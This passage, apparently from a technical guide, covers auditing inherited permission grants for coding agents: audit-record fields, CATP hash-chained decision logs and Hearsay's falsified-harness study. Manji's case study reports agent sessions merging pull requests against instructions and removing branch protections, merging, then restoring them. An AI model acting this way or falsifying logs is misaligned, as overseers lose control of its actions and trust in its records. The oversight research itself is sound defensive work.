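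A saved answer is easier to recognise. In an unattended run, a call that matches a rule saved by "don't ask again" has the source `user_permanent`, whereas in a terminal session later matches appear as `config`. If no approver program is attached to the run, nobody could have given an approval during it, so `user_permanent` marks an inherited grant. If the job on the developer's laptop uses her old approval for `git push`, the log will show that source. An alert for `user_permanent` in unattended runs would take almost no effort to add.

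By default, the event leaves out the command. Maintainers can set `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` to log commands and tool inputs, though these may contain secrets. Claude Code records origins better in other events. It reports whether each hook came from user, project, local, command-line or organisation settings or from a plugin, and gives a similar scope for each MCP server. Adding the same information to allowed calls would remove most of the guesswork about where their permission came from.

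The export is off by default. A project's settings can't turn it on or redirect it, but they can turn off the logs unless the managed settings, a `--settings` file or the environment that starts Claude Code sets the same variable. Maintainers who run the agent on outside contributions should therefore set that variable in the workflow. They should also add the job's name as a custom label, because a run that uses an API key has no personal account to record.

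### The fields of an audit record

Even with every event type logged, the logs don't show who created a rule or why, so an audit has to combine them with settings files and the project's history. No vendor or standard defines a record for this purpose. The schema below brings together the evidence that inherited grants usually lack, including the session token and the file digests that Wang and Hossen proposed.

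| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who granted it | The person who decided, and the account or program that recorded the decision |
| When | The date and time of the decision |
| Where | The file, command or system that holds the grant, and on which machine |
| For what scope | The exact rule, and the jobs and agents that may use it |
| Bound to which content | A commit or a digest of the relevant files, or "nothing" |
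| Until when | An end date, or the change that ends the grant |
| Which runs used it | Run identifiers, with the number of matching calls |

The form has to allow "unknown" as an answer to who approved a grant. If it requires a name, people will probably enter the account owner, who may never have made the decision.

Suppose the maintainers audit last night's run on the long-lived runner before they turn on the new check. The run had four grants, and its exported log includes commands. The dates and counts here are invented.

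| Field | `npm run lint` | Edits in `src` | `npm test` | `npm publish` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A maintainer | The same maintainer | A colleague committed the rule; an engineer trusted the folder | Unknown |
| When | November 2 | November 2 | March 10 for the rule; unknown for the trust | Unknown |
| Where | Workflow file | Workflow file | Project settings; trust record on the runner | Runner account's settings |
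| Scope | This job | This job | Any run in the trusted project | Any run under this account that loads its settings |
| Bound to | Digest of `package.json` and the checker's settings | Nothing beyond the path | Nothing | Nothing |
| Until | January 31 | January 31 | No end date | No end date |
| Used last night | 6 calls | 9 edits | 2 calls | No calls |
| Decision | Keep | Keep | Renew | Revoke |

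The maintainers keep both declared rules. They have an owner, an end date and a clear purpose, and the run used them.

The agent used `npm test` to check that its fixes hadn't broken anything, which is a good reason to allow it. The maintainers renew it by adding the rule to the workflow file with the same end date and extending the digest to the files that define the tests. They then delete the engineer's trust record, because otherwise the runner would also accept any allow rule that somebody later commits to the project.

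Nobody can explain why the account allows `npm publish`, and fixing indentation doesn't require it. Before deleting the rule, the maintainers search the logs of other jobs and find that the nightly release uses it. They declare the permission in the release workflow, then remove it from the account's settings. Without the field that lists which runs used the grant, they might have broken the release, or kept the rule for fear of breaking it.

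With the check turned on, the next run has three permissions in *D* and the same three in *E*.

### CATP writes the decision down before the call runs

These records are more useful if they preserve the rules as they stood when the agent acted. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, describes a program that does this. CATP runs as a hook in Claude Code or Codex, applies its own policy to each call, and produces evidence that an auditor can check later on another machine. It works in five steps:

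1. The harness passes a proposed call to CATP, which converts it to a standard form containing the tool's name and input.
2. CATP loads its policy and applies the first rule that matches. It computes a SHA-256 digest of the policy and another of the call, which fixes the versions it used for the decision.
3. CATP saves the full call and adds an entry to its log with the decision, the matching rule, the reason, the time and both digests. It waits until the disk has stored the entry.
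4. CATP returns its decision to the harness. If it couldn't write the entry, it blocks the call.
5. Later, CATP can sign a receipt for that entry. An auditor checks the receipt with CATP's public key and an exported copy of the log.

Each entry also includes the digest of the previous one, so the entries form a chain. If *eᵢ* is the content of entry *i*, its digest is *cᵢ* = SHA-256(*eᵢ*, *cᵢ₋₁*), leaving aside the formatting. Changing an old entry changes its digest, which then no longer matches the value stored in the next entry.

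If a maintainer edits the policy next week, last night's receipt still contains the digest of the old version. That is better evidence than Claude Code's `config`, and CATP also records which rule matched. However, that rule belongs to CATP's own policy, so the entry doesn't show whether Claude Code then relied on a flag or on somebody's saved answer. CATP allows calls that match none of its rules, so the style-fixing job would still need `dontAsk` mode.

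Zhou found a serious gap in the receipt verifier. A receipt copies several facts from the log, but the verifier didn't check five of them against the original entry: the decision, the tool, the reason, the matching rule and the time. It could therefore accept a correctly signed receipt that listed a call as allowed when the log recorded it as denied.

The verifier gave the right answer in eight of 13 test cases. After Zhou added the five comparisons, it got all 13 right on the same files. Zhou needed a signing key to make the false receipts, so an outsider without the key couldn't have made them. The danger was that a fault in the signing program could produce a false receipt that passed every check.

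CATP added a median of about 85 milliseconds per call compared with starting the same program without a policy. Including startup, each call took about 230 milliseconds, so 40 calls would add roughly nine seconds to a run. Issuing a receipt took about 184 milliseconds, and checking one took about 174. These delays are small for a job that already waits for a model and a test suite.

The chain can't show that somebody deleted its newest entries, because the remaining ones still fit together. Zhou tested this with a 600-entry log and a separately stored checkpoint covering the first 400 entries. When Zhou cut the log to 350 entries, it passed its own check but failed the check against the checkpoint. When Zhou cut it to 550, it passed both. CATP prepares checkpoints but doesn't publish them, so maintainers have to send copies somewhere the runner can't change them.

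Even a perfect receipt proves only that the holder of the key signed a particular decision. It doesn't prove that the harness then ran the call, that the log is complete or that the policy was sensible. The auditor also has to trust the machine that ran CATP.

The conversion in the first step can lose information too. The adapter for Codex joined a command's separate arguments with spaces, so two different commands produced the same digest. Zhou made these inputs by hand and didn't show that Codex would produce them. A more practical problem is that Codex's file-editing tool has no separate field for the path, so a rule that blocked writes to a `secrets` folder in Claude Code allowed them in Codex.

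### Records that the agent's operator does not write

CATP, the harness and the agent usually run on the same machine under the same operator. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the records they produce can't establish that every action followed a policy. If an agent takes an unapproved action and leaves it out of the log, the log can be identical to one from a month in which every action was approved. An auditor who reads only the log can't tell these cases apart, and so can't safely conclude that every action complied.

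Signatures on log entries can't reveal an action that was never logged. To detect one, the auditor needs a record kept by someone else that would have shown the action. Disproving the claim that every action was approved is easier than proving it, because one unapproved action is enough if the list of approvals is complete.

Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's written policy requires a grant, issued before sending, that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. For one email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window, and the separate server that issues grants has no record of approval. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the firm's claim. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log, so Zhao counts the case as undecidable rather than as a violation.

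The firm's mail gateway also recorded four emails, while the agent's log listed three, even though the log's signature was valid. The extra email came from an account that people could also use, so the gateway's independent record didn't show whether the agent or a person sent it.

A saved allow rule is more like the chat confirmation than the grant, because the harness writes it on the machine where the agent runs, and an agent with broad shell access might be able to add one itself. The maintainers could give more weight to a rule in a protected workflow file, because the hosting service keeps a separate record of who changed it.

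Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, show that missing records are a practical problem. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then altered one harness to write false records in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half and inventing a sentence in the rest. The harness's own chain of digests still verified in all 28 runs.

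They also found gaps that nobody had planted. An unmodified harness called SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, 19 of its 28 runs with one model had incomplete records, and nothing in those records indicated that anything was missing.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them.

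| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model could not tell the altered copies from the originals side by side, so clumsier edits would probably be easier to spot.

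A ledger kept outside the harness did much better. It recorded the messages between the harness and the model, along with the processes that the harness started. A program looked for anything that appeared in only the ledger or only the harness's own account. It flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of 84 clean ones, using rules fixed in advance on runs with a model that was new to it. Giving the ledger to the model readers barely changed how often they identified the fault in a run, which suggests that maintainers should automate the comparison.

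Zhao's proof assumes that an operator may leave actions out but never invents them. However, Dai and colleagues made their harness invent text. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the harness recorded every outside event and whether every recorded event has an outside trace.

The style-fixing job already has some independent records. The hosting service records pushes, and the package registry records releases. The model provider may also keep copies of the model's messages, which in Dai and colleagues' test matched the ledger exactly. Comparing these records with the harness's log would expose a push or release missing from the log, but not a file that a command quietly read on the runner. To detect that, the maintainers would need a ledger like Dai and colleagues'.

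### When agents approve through a person's account

An independent service can record an action accurately without showing who decided on it. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes this problem at Bashi AI, a financial software company with a three-person engineering team. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions under his own GitHub account. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change before it reached the main branch.

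Manji compared GitHub's records with saved agent sessions. Excluding automated dependency updates, all 263 merges into the main branch from October 3 to 16 had a passing test and an approval from a second account. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded those approvals as his.

Manji made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record, so nobody can now tell which of the 71 merges a human decided on. The other 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts. At least one of the engineers also used agents to draft reviews, although that engineer reported checking the findings before posting them.

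The agents could also change the rules they worked under. On September 25, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session removed that protection, and that session and its helpers merged nine changes before restoring it. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Someone who checked only the settings afterward would have found the rule in place.

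Written instructions had not prevented unwanted actions by agents. In August, a session that Manji had told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but only three were fully enforced by a technical control.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people who own the code. He also advises keeping agents away from protection settings and recording the reason for every change to those settings. His team had not tried most of these measures when he wrote. The study covers one small company, and Manji directed the agents and chose which incidents to report. However, the count of 71 comes from platform records and transcripts.

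The "who" field for an inherited grant is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's telemetry attributes every command and file edit in a session to the account of the developer who started it. If an agent changes a settings file during that session, the log records the change under her name. A grant should count as hers only if she confirmed it through a channel the agent can't use.

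### What renewals cost and whether anybody reads them

End dates limit the damage from grants that everybody has forgotten. Renewing grants adds regular work, but not necessarily much. A team with four jobs and five grants per job would make about 80 renewal decisions a year if each grant lasted 90 days.

Grants tied to files can need renewing far more often. At the rate Hossen measured, about one commit in ten, a single such grant would need renewing about five times a week in a project with 50 commits a week.

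Manji's data suggest how people handle such frequent renewals. GitHub cancels an approval when somebody later changes the code. This happened 106 times on 84 pull requests during the weeks when the team worked under the approval rule. Reviewers approved 83 of those pull requests again before the merge and the other one five hours after it. The sample contains only pull requests that the team eventually merged, so it can't show how often reviewers refused to renew an approval.

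In 29 of the 106 cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main one. One engineer described approving an unchanged comparison again as "close to zero effort". That ease is a reason to doubt the value of such renewals. If nothing relevant has changed, the reviewer has nothing new to judge and may get used to approving without looking. They could then do the same with the occasional renewal that matters.

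The engineers found review useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or unusual input values. A request to renew a grant could similarly show what the agent did under it. A maintainer who sees only "Allow `npm test` for another 90 days?" has little to examine. The request would be more useful if it added, for example, that 41 runs used the rule, that the test configuration changed last Tuesday, and that two runs contacted a server for the first time.

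Zhao suggests approving a defined batch of actions in advance instead of asking about each one, since repeated requests may lead people to trust the system too readily. A workflow's allow rules already work this way. But the batch has to stay narrow enough for a person to understand. Approving a list that includes unrestricted shell access would save time, but the approver would have no clear idea of what they had allowed.

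A renewal should also contain only conditions that the software can enforce. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two changes with a written precondition, but GitHub counted these as ordinary approvals, so both changes went in without the precondition being met. If a maintainer wants to renew `npm test` only for the main branch, the limit has to be in the rule or the workflow, not in a comment beside it.

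The safest default for most grants is to lapse unless someone renews them. Once a grant lapses, the harness denies any call that depends on it, and the job should fail visibly so that somebody notices. Deny rules and protective hooks should have no automatic end date, because their expiry would widen what the agent can do. For the style-fixing job, the maintainers could review the three allow rules together every quarter and ask for an earlier renewal only when one of the bound files changes. An unused rule would disappear at its end date without a renewal request, and a maintainer who later needed it could add it back through an ordinary reviewed change.
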